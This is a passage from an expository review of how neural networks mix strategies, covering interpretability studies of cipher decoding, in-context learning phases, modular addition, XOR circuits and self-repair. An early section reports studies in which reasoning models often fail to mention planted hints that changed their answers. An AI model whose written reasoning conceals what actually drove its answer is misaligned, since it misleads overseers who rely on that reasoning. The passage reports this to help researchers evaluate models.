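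The replies in the game show both kinds of variation. Foster read a sample of them, and all 16 from Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. Some sampled replies from models playing as Column chose Right because the equilibrium gives it a higher probability, while others chose Left because it would earn the two players more money in total. These replies reach a decision in different ways, but none describes a random draw.

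### Do models mention the hints they use?

A model's written reasoning may not describe the method it used. Siegler had to check children's reports against their solution times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when evidence from inside the network pointed to a different method. Coherent writing is also a weaker sign of a correct solution in models than in people. On the problems that both groups solved, Li and colleagues scored the logical coherence of correct human solutions at 1.81 out of 2 and of incorrect ones at 1.02, a difference of 0.79. For models, the difference was only 0.18.

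Researchers can test written reasoning by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints included an opinion to agree with, a visual pattern and metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young measured how often the reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint.

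The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to disclose consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that gave an opinion to agree with (53.9%). Young followed the design of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's developer and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

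Part of the variation arises because it is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In cases where the model was given an opinion it could agree with, two of the methods matched barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss as an effect of the classification method.

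Results also depend on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues more often than ordinary models do, though this varied greatly with the cue. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, the shortcuts that raise a model's score would be the hardest to find in its reasoning.

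If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the model may still have used it, and the chance of this depends on how often the model acknowledges the hints it uses. Suppose a hint determines 20% of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it acknowledges 90% of the hints it uses, the chance that the hint determined an answer with no acknowledgement is about 2%. If it acknowledges only 25%, the chance is about 16%, barely lower than the 20% an evaluator would assume without reading the reasoning. These acknowledgement rates also come from planted hints, and a model may acknowledge a heuristic it learned in training more or less often.

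*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the models' reasoning itself, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", and found that the answers changed accordingly. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in 14.2% and 1.0% of cases. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer even when the model's later explanation omits that influence.

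### Wrong steps, right answers

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) directly compared models' written steps with their answers. The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings written in shift ciphers. These ciphers move every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. The models were to decode one letter at a time, writing down each result before giving the final word.

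They chose this task because different strategies predict different patterns of accuracy:

- Exact reasoning would succeed at every shift.
- Noisy reasoning would fail more often on larger shifts, because each letter takes more steps. If the model can also count forward, the hardest shift is 13, since a shift of 25 requires only one step forward.
- Memorisation would do best at 13, by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers.
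- A preference for probable text would favour common words over nonsense strings.

GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote out its steps, and scored zero at most shifts when it didn't. With written steps, its accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and rose again towards shift 25, as noisy reasoning predicts, but it also peaked at shift 13, where it decoded 70% of common words and 26% of nonsense strings. A logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from several factors at once, found clear effects of the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer.

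The regression cannot show whether GPT-4 combined these influences on every word or relied on different ones for different words. The evidence for memorisation also comes from only 25 shifts, and mainly from one of them. Comparing the written letters with the final word is more informative. The table shows the results, with 100 strings in each row.

| | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
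|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 4, common words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Shift 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Shift 13, common words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Shift 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers for common words at shift 13, but before 55 of them, it wrote letters that spelled something else. Someone who read only the final answers would think it had decoded these words letter by letter. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model has two paths to the answer at this shift, one through the written letters and one directly from the coded text, and that its answer may depend on both.

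The common words are weak evidence for the second path, because GPT-4 could have corrected a misspelling, for example by guessing STAY from the letters S, T, A, Z. Such corrections would also explain the 34 rescued words at shift 4. Nonsense strings are a better test because they can't be guessed this way. At shift 4, GPT-4 gave the right answer after 1 of 79 incorrect sets of letters, compared with 19 of 84 at shift 13.

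GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised these nonsense strings, so it probably memorised which letters replace each other at shift 13. A table of those replacements decodes any text at shift 13 but fails at every other shift, so it is an exact method for shift 13 but a heuristic for shift ciphers in general.

The written letters also don't show which method the model used within each step. To decode D at shift 22, it can count back 22 places or forward 4, and either way the line reads "D → H". GPT-4's errors at large shifts often matched counting the right number of places in the wrong direction, such as counting back 4 from D to get Z. This suggests that the model used both methods and sometimes confused them.

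Finally, the researchers told GPT-4 to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter. Its performance fell to about the same level as without written steps. GPT-4 therefore needed the letters it wrote, even though its final answer often did not match them.

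## How do competing strategies rise and fall during training?

It is hard to check a claim that GPT-4 mixed two methods on a cipher, because nobody has a full list of the methods it might use. Such claims are easier to check in small networks, which researchers can train on tasks whose possible solutions they can write as formulas. They can also save copies of the network during training (checkpoints) and repeat the training from different random starting points (seeds).

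### Four ways to continue a sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its weights. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. They generated between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each, and drew each training sequence from one of these chains, chosen at random.

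A network can predict the next state by inference, using only the sequence in front of it, or by retrieval, working out which of the training chains probably produced the sequence. Either way, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. With pairs, the two formulas are

inference: P(j | i) = (1 + n_ij) / (k + n_i)

retrieval: P(j | i) = Σ_c P(c | sequence) · T_c(i, j).

Here *i* is the current state, *j* is a possible next state, and *k* is the number of states. The count n_ij is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, and n_i is the number of times any state has followed *i*. T_c(i, j) is the probability that chain *c* moves from *i* to *j*.

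The table applies all four methods to an invented case with two states and two training chains. One chain changes state 90% of the time and the other 50%. The sequence so far is A B A B A B A.

| Method | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|
| Inference from single states | 43% |
| Inference from pairs | 80% |
| Retrieval from single states | 70% |
| Retrieval from pairs | 89% |

Retrieval from pairs is the best method for sequences from the training chains. On a new chain that changes state 70% of the time, its predictions would move towards those for one of the two training chains, while inference from pairs would approach the right answer as the sequence got longer.

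Park and colleagues then looked for the weighted average of the four methods that came closest to the network's own predictions. They chose weights w_a, none of them negative and adding up to 1, to minimise the average of

[p_network − Σ_a w_a · p_a]².

The fit was almost perfect in every setting. The network relied on retrieval when there were few training chains and on inference when there were many. With 64 chains, it moved from inference based on single states to inference based on pairs, and after about 1,000 training steps it slowly switched to retrieval from pairs. This last change improved its predictions on the training chains but worsened them on new ones, a loss researchers call transience. In a run with 128 chains, the error on training chains fell smoothly while the weights shifted, so someone watching only that error would have missed the changes.

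An average with adjustable weights can fit a network's behavior well without describing how the network works, but Park and colleagues had other evidence. Weights estimated only from the training chains predicted how the network's error on new chains would rise and fall. Shuffling the states in a sequence, which destroys information about pairs, harmed the network's performance in the phases when it was expected to rely on pairs. They could also reconstruct the training chains from the network's neurons after it had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using inference from pairs.

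### Simple first, accurate later

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why a network would first learn a general method and then abandon it. They reduced the choice to a memorising predictor, M, which assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, G, which assumes that every prompt comes from the wider distribution that produced those tasks.

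One of the three tasks is to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. If each training urn contained either 20% or 80% red balls, and six of the ten balls drawn so far are red, M assigns more probability to the 80% urn and gives red a probability of 76%. G doesn't use the training urns and gives red 58%. A network that gives red 67% is about halfway between them.

Their formula for the network's prediction is

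p = w · M + (1 − w) · G, with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) and

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

*N* is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's average error is than G's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The researchers estimated each one as the compressed file size of the code and data the predictor needs. M has to store every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and *w* is close to 0. As *N* grows, M's lower error counts for more, and *w* eventually approaches 1.

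The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0. Writing ΔK for the whole complexity term, this happens at

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, doubling ΔK / ΔL makes the generalising phase last four times as long. With very many tasks, M and G make nearly the same predictions, so ΔL is close to zero and the network might never switch from G to M.

The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted for each setting to checkpoints from 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's predictions on a regression task, and it did about as well on the urn task. It also worked for combinations of training time and task variety not used for fitting. Most of these combinations lie well inside one phase, where a single predictor is nearly enough, so the high scores mainly show that the formula puts the boundary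 between phases in the right place. The researchers tested it only on sequences from the training tasks.

The formula describes a network's output, and a network can output an average of two predictions without containing two mechanisms. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reports transience in kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples and cannot form circuits. On the regression task, it first learned the average of the training tasks, then something close to the generalising solution, and finally the memorising one. In the paper's analysis, the generalising solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one, so a learner reaches it on the way to memorising.

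This account also made a prediction about transformers. When Turnbull and Simon removed the finer statistical details that distinguish the training tasks from a bell-shaped distribution, without changing the number of tasks, the networks took much longer to memorise them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, a 2026 study of Markov chains, reports evidence that looks more like discrete strategies. The training error plateaued near the levels expected from individual predictors. But kernel regression also learns in phases, so plateaus do not prove that a network has separate mechanisms. Experiments on the network's parts provide better evidence.

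### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied how strategies compete during the training of a two-layer transformer. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The network had to label the third character. Each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from earlier training.

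The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the network was learning from the prompt or relying on memory. If X had always had label 24 and Y label 25 in training, the prompt paired X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network then had to label X. A network that learns from the prompt answers 25, while one that relies on memory answers 24. Early in training the network mostly followed the prompt, and by the end it relied on memory. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

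By the end of training, the network seemed to use its memory to choose between the labels in the prompt. The researchers call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning ("constrained recall" below). It was not pure memory, since the network hardly ever gave the right label when that label was missing from the prompt.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. The checkpoints behaved almost as they had before, except at the very start of training. When the researchers froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on. So the two strategies use nearly the same second layer, which copies a label from the prompt. The first layer determines whether the second copies the label next to a matching character or the label learned in training.

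Sharing also helps the first strategy develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of the finished network. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier in-context phase, so the researchers trained another network on data that only constrained recall could solve. This network's second layer also helped, provided the layer came from a checkpoint between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training.

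They summarised the interaction in a small model with the loss

(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · ‖a‖² · ‖d‖².

E₁, the error of in-context learning, depends on the vectors *a*, *b* and *c*. E₂, the error of constrained recall, depends on *d*, *b* and *c*. The strategies share *b* and *c*, but the last term of the loss penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*. In simulations, *d* was longer and took more time to learn, so in-context learning appeared first. It then faded because only constrained recall can bring the loss to zero when μ is above zero.

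If μ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the competing strategy, so the researchers made the character in the question an exact copy of the one in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network.

Methods that count mechanisms by deleting parts of a network can undercount when strategies share parts. Deleting this network's second layer would disable both strategies, which could be mistaken for evidence that there is only one.

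### The clock and the pizza

Two strategies can also both give the right answer to every question. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which adds angles on a circle, as GPT-J appears to do. Others used a method the researchers named Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

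On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so a network can determine the sum from the line. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum.

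For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle *w* apart, the logits for answer *c* are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The last factor is 1 for the right answer in both formulas, so in the Pizza formula the support for that answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the clock face, the support is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7.

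Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. It is how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's.

| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
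| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity (maximum 100%) | 99% | 33% |

When the researchers kept only one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits. The Clock formula explained 75%, which might have seemed a good result to someone who hadn't considered the Pizza formula.

The Pizza network also combines several copies of its algorithm. With only its main circle, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. Other networks scored between Clock and Pizza on the two measures, perhaps because some of their circles used the Clock algorithm and others used the Pizza algorithm.

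These two algorithms don't cover all the solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones represented numbers as clear circles.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, disputes that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms and treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the circles together leave only one.

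In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks released by Zhong and colleagues. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the input to each group of neurons formed the flat disc that comes from adding the two positions, as in Pizza. The neurons in both were also most active when the two numbers were close together, a pattern thought to distinguish Pizza from Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock form is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

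That is good evidence against two separate ways of representing the sum at this layer. The outputs still differ, since the logits depend strongly on the distance between the numbers in only one network. To predict which sums will fail when a circle is removed, one still needs to distinguish the two networks.

### Same test score, opposite rules

Repeated training runs are most informative when the strategies agree on the training data but not elsewhere. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does chase the cats that do wait" should become "Does my dog chase the cats that do wait?" The network can move either the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). These are the same word in every training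 question, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't bark does swim", where the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who bark does swim?"

The researchers trained models from 50 random seeds on each version of the data, and all of them reached 100% on ordinary test questions. Their results on the diagnostic sentences depended on a second training task, copying statements. No model learned the hierarchical rule when none of the copied statements had a clause between subject and verb, such as "who doesn't bark" in "My dog who doesn't bark does swim", but most learned it when all of the statements had one.

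When the copied statements were mixed, some runs never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this by the average change in diagnostic accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

TV = (1/T) · Σ_t |A_t − A_{t−1}|.

A run that alternates between 10% and 90% has a TV of 0.8, and one that stays at 50% has a TV of 0. In these experiments, every run with a stable score ended near 0% or 100%, so it had adopted one rule throughout. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the linear rule, some stable runs ended near 0% and others near 100%, even though they trained on identical data.

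But a network can have a stable score and still use more than one rule. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than 5, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

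*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar effect of variety. Networks trained on larger vocabularies passed a test that reversed the roles of words, while networks trained on a small vocabulary in which each word always had the same role failed it.

### What checkpoints and repeated runs add

If a finished model gets half of the diagnostic sentences right, its score could have been steady for the last 50 checkpoints, or it could have jumped between 10% and 90%. If it jumped, the result depends on when training stopped, and another 2,000 steps could change it substantially. An evaluator who tests only the final checkpoint can't tell which happened, however many questions they ask.

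Checkpoints are like the repeated sessions in which psychologists saw children's strategies overlap. They suggest which strategies to look for in the final model. A strategy that was dominant earlier may still be present, as in the period when Singh and colleagues' network used two strategies. It may also have disappeared, so the final model still has to be tested. The checkpoints also have to start early enough to capture the earlier strategies, and those used to study Pythia's arithmetic may not have.

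Repeating training with different random seeds shows which results follow from the data and architecture and which come from chance, but it takes many runs. If 10% of seeds settle on a different rule, nine runs will miss it 39% of the time, while 50 runs will miss it 0.5% of the time. Nine seeds are available for Pythia-14M, a very small language model that *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined at 154 checkpoints per seed. For the largest models, even nine full training runs would be very expensive. Developers also release a single model, and repeated runs cannot show which rule that model uses.

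### From small models to large ones

The timing of these changes probably does not carry over to large models. When Park and colleagues made their network's vectors four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before it used inference from pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more readily. But in Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning faded much more slowly in the larger networks than in the small one. The tasks and architectures differ too much to support a general rule about size.

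The variety of the training data also matters, and language models learn from far more varied data than these networks did. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that enough variety could postpone memorisation indefinitely. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) concludes from a solvable model of text topics that memorisation is inevitable as the training data grow, unless the number of parameters or the training budget is too small. Under both accounts, a large model may stop training while it still generalises, but neither shows whether a given model has done so.

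Differences between seeds may shrink as models get larger. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But they compared average predictions on text, and agreement on ordinary text does not show that large models share a rule. Qin and colleagues' runs were equally accurate on ordinary questions and still followed opposite rules on the diagnostic ones.

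Nobody can write down the memorising and generalising predictors for ordinary language, so evaluators cannot calculate the weights there as Park and Wurgaft did. The test of swapping labels in a prompt requires only that two strategies give different answers. An evaluator with access to a large model's checkpoints could run that test on each checkpoint.

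## When can a mixture not be told from a single algorithm?

Swapping the labels in a prompt separates two strategies because they then give different answers. An evaluator has to think of both strategies before choosing a question that separates them. Suppose a model has to say whether n² + n + 41 is prime, and the test covers every *n* from 0 to 39. The correct answer is yes all forty times, so a model that searches for divisors and a model that always says yes both score 100%. They first differ at n = 40, where the expression equals 41 × 41 and the correct answer is no.

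A wider range of questions would quickly distinguish this pair, but other pairs differ much more rarely. If two procedures disagree on 1% of inputs, 300 random questions have a 5% chance of missing every disagreement. Some pairs, such as the addition rule and the buggy rule on the balance scale, never disagree, so no number of answers can distinguish them. Activity inside a network can distinguish some of these pairs, but several explanations may fit that evidence too.

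### 45,543 explanations of seven neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check a huge number of possible explanations of it. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true.

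The researchers first ran parts of the network on their own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activity. They found 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two formulas for XOR and used interchange interventions to find neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas fitted, and 159 mappings between formula and network passed every test.

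A second network of the same size shows that the labellings depend on where we draw the line between "off" and "on". One of its neurons is least active when both inputs are true, more active when only one is, and most active when neither is. It computes "not both" if we draw the line at −0.003 and "neither" if we draw it at 0.321.

Other labels differ only on inputs that never occur. Suppose one neuron computes "not both", another computes "neither", and a third receives their outputs. "Neither" can't be true when "not both" is false, so the third neuron receives only three of the four possible combinations. On those three, "or" and "copy the first input" give the same result, so both labels fit.

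The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. In this second network, the interchange test ruled out all but four of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tried. Two of those four can use the same pair of neurons and differ only in swapping true and false at the intermediate steps. Other explanations differ in substance, for example by assigning the same step to different neurons.

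As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer valid explanations per task than these results suggest, but nobody can list all the explanations to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

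Even more explanations pass a lenient test. Researchers often test a circuit in a language model while keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Mechanisms are hardest to count when a network has two pathways that can each produce the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a circuit with either pathway alone would reproduce the network's behaviour. A researcher who stopped after finding one such circuit would report a single mechanism.

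### A mapping that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search, which Pîslar and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, assumes that a quantity lies along certain directions in a layer's activity. The general definition of a match between a network and a causal model has no such limit. It allows any reversible recoding φ of the activity before the swap:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b), with some coordinates taken from φ(h_s)).

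As before, h_b is the activity on the original problem and h_s the activity on the donor. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
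- For every layer and every answer, some activity in that layer leads to that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are weak assumptions. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds in transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. They also tested 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activity.

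The proof relies on a layer having far more possible states than there are inputs. The recoding can therefore give each ordinary state a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs, so the combination matches no ordinary state. The recoding can then send this combination to any unused state, and there is always one from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

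Suppose a partial sum from 6 + 9 + 1 is swapped into 2 + 3 + 4. If the network adds the first two numbers first, the swap should give 15 + 4 = 19. A suitable recoding could turn the mixed code into nearly the same activity as 9 + 9 + 1 produces, and the network would answer 19. If the network adds the last two numbers first, the swap should give 2 + 10 = 12, and another recoding could produce nearly the same activity as 4 + 4 + 4. Because the recoding computes the sum, both orders of addition would pass the test whatever the network normally does.

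The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a recoding in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. In one task, a network received two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. Even when this network's weights were random and untrained, the most complex recoding reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

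The same result held in Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. With a complex recoding, it matched randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. It also matched the two smallest models after training, but less closely, although neither had learned the task. It matched the largest model, with 410 million parameters, almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including those before step 3,000, when the model began to learn the task.

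Restricting the recoding makes the test informative again. The strictest option is to allow no recoding, so each quantity must have its own neurons. The usual choice is to allow only rotations, which assumes that models store quantities along directions. One reason to expect this is that every attention head and MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can pick out a direction in one step. The restriction still allows the circular number representations found in arithmetic, because a circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions.

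There is also some empirical support. In the largest Pythia model, the score for rotations rose roughly as the model's accuracy rose. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal justification. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. Later layers can also process information that doesn't lie along a direction, so a failed search among rotations doesn't prove a quantity is absent.

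### When removing a part changes little

A simpler way to look for mechanisms is to remove components one at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual criterion that a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. A component can fail this test and still help produce the behaviour in the intact network, because other components may compensate when it is removed.

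*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows how strong this compensation can be in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

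For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less once the layer supporting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

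Such a repair can make an important layer look nearly irrelevant. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 higher than that of the only alternative, which gives it a probability of 95%, and one layer contributes 2 of those 3 logits. Without repair, removing that layer would lower the probability to 73%. If the rest of the network restores 70% of the lost logits, the probability falls only to 92%.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy network whose output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals the input *u*. In one version, *f* = −*x*, so a later part of the network always cancels *x*. In the other, *f* is zero as long as *x* = *u*, and becomes *u* if anything changes *x*. Setting *x* to zero leaves the output unchanged in both versions, but only the second contains a replacement for *x*.

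Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text and found that the rest of the model compensated for the loss in several model families. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect involves no other mechanism. Before computing the logits, a network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and D is the change in the head's direct effect, then

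change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D.

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change of scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that counteract the head and stop when it is removed.

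### Backup or second strategy?

Only components that take over the removed head's work are candidates for a second mechanism. To tell whether such a component is part of a blend, researchers have to measure its contribution both before and after the removal. If it adds 1 to the right answer's logit both times, the two mechanisms were working in parallel. If it adds 0 before and 1 after, it is a backup, and the intact model did not use it for that answer.

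Heads that serve as backups on one kind of input may be in normal use on another. When GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, certain heads copy the right name to the end. If those heads are removed, others, called backup name movers, take over. Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, the backups also copy names in the intact model. The backups also start copying if they receive the input that normally goes to the main heads, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. The model therefore has several mechanisms for copying names and may use different ones on different texts. But both groups may carry out the same procedure, in which case they would count as one strategy.

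Measuring contributions in the intact network has a weakness too, because later layers may cancel what a component adds. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such cancellation during normal operation in five of seven model families. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). If the two contributions are equally large, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added.

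Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels a contribution selectively, removing some parts entirely and strengthening others. A cue that is clear in one layer's output might therefore never affect the answer. To count the cue as part of a mixture, researchers need to show that changing it alone changes the answer.

### What the replies settle

Testing on new cases is the best way to detect an overly flexible mapping. Sutter and colleagues repeated the name experiment with different names for training and testing. The complex recoding still worked perfectly on the trained model but failed on the randomly initialised one, so its earlier success on the random model probably depended on the particular names. New cases are less useful when several explanations generalise equally well. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every perfect explanation of that network already fits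 all of them.

Researchers can separate explanations that agree on every input by choosing interventions for which the explanations predict different results. In the XOR network, one could set the "not both" neuron to its activity from a run where both inputs are true, and the "neither" neuron to its activity from a run where both are false. The next neuron should then be on if it computes "or" and off if it copies the "not both" neuron. Removing single components can also expose a missing pathway. If removing the first of two pathways leaves the answer unchanged, a circuit with only that pathway is incomplete. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adding such tests makes the explanation identifiable in this case.

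But these interventions can put a network into states that no input produces. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind causal claims, and it lists one that these experiments need, which is that replacing activity does not switch on a dormant circuit. If it does, the result describes what the network can do rather than what it normally does. Rushing and Nanda suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as keeping the final rescaling fixed and not replacing activity with zeros. Even a perfect intervention cannot distinguish two explanations that differ only by swapping the names "true" and "false".

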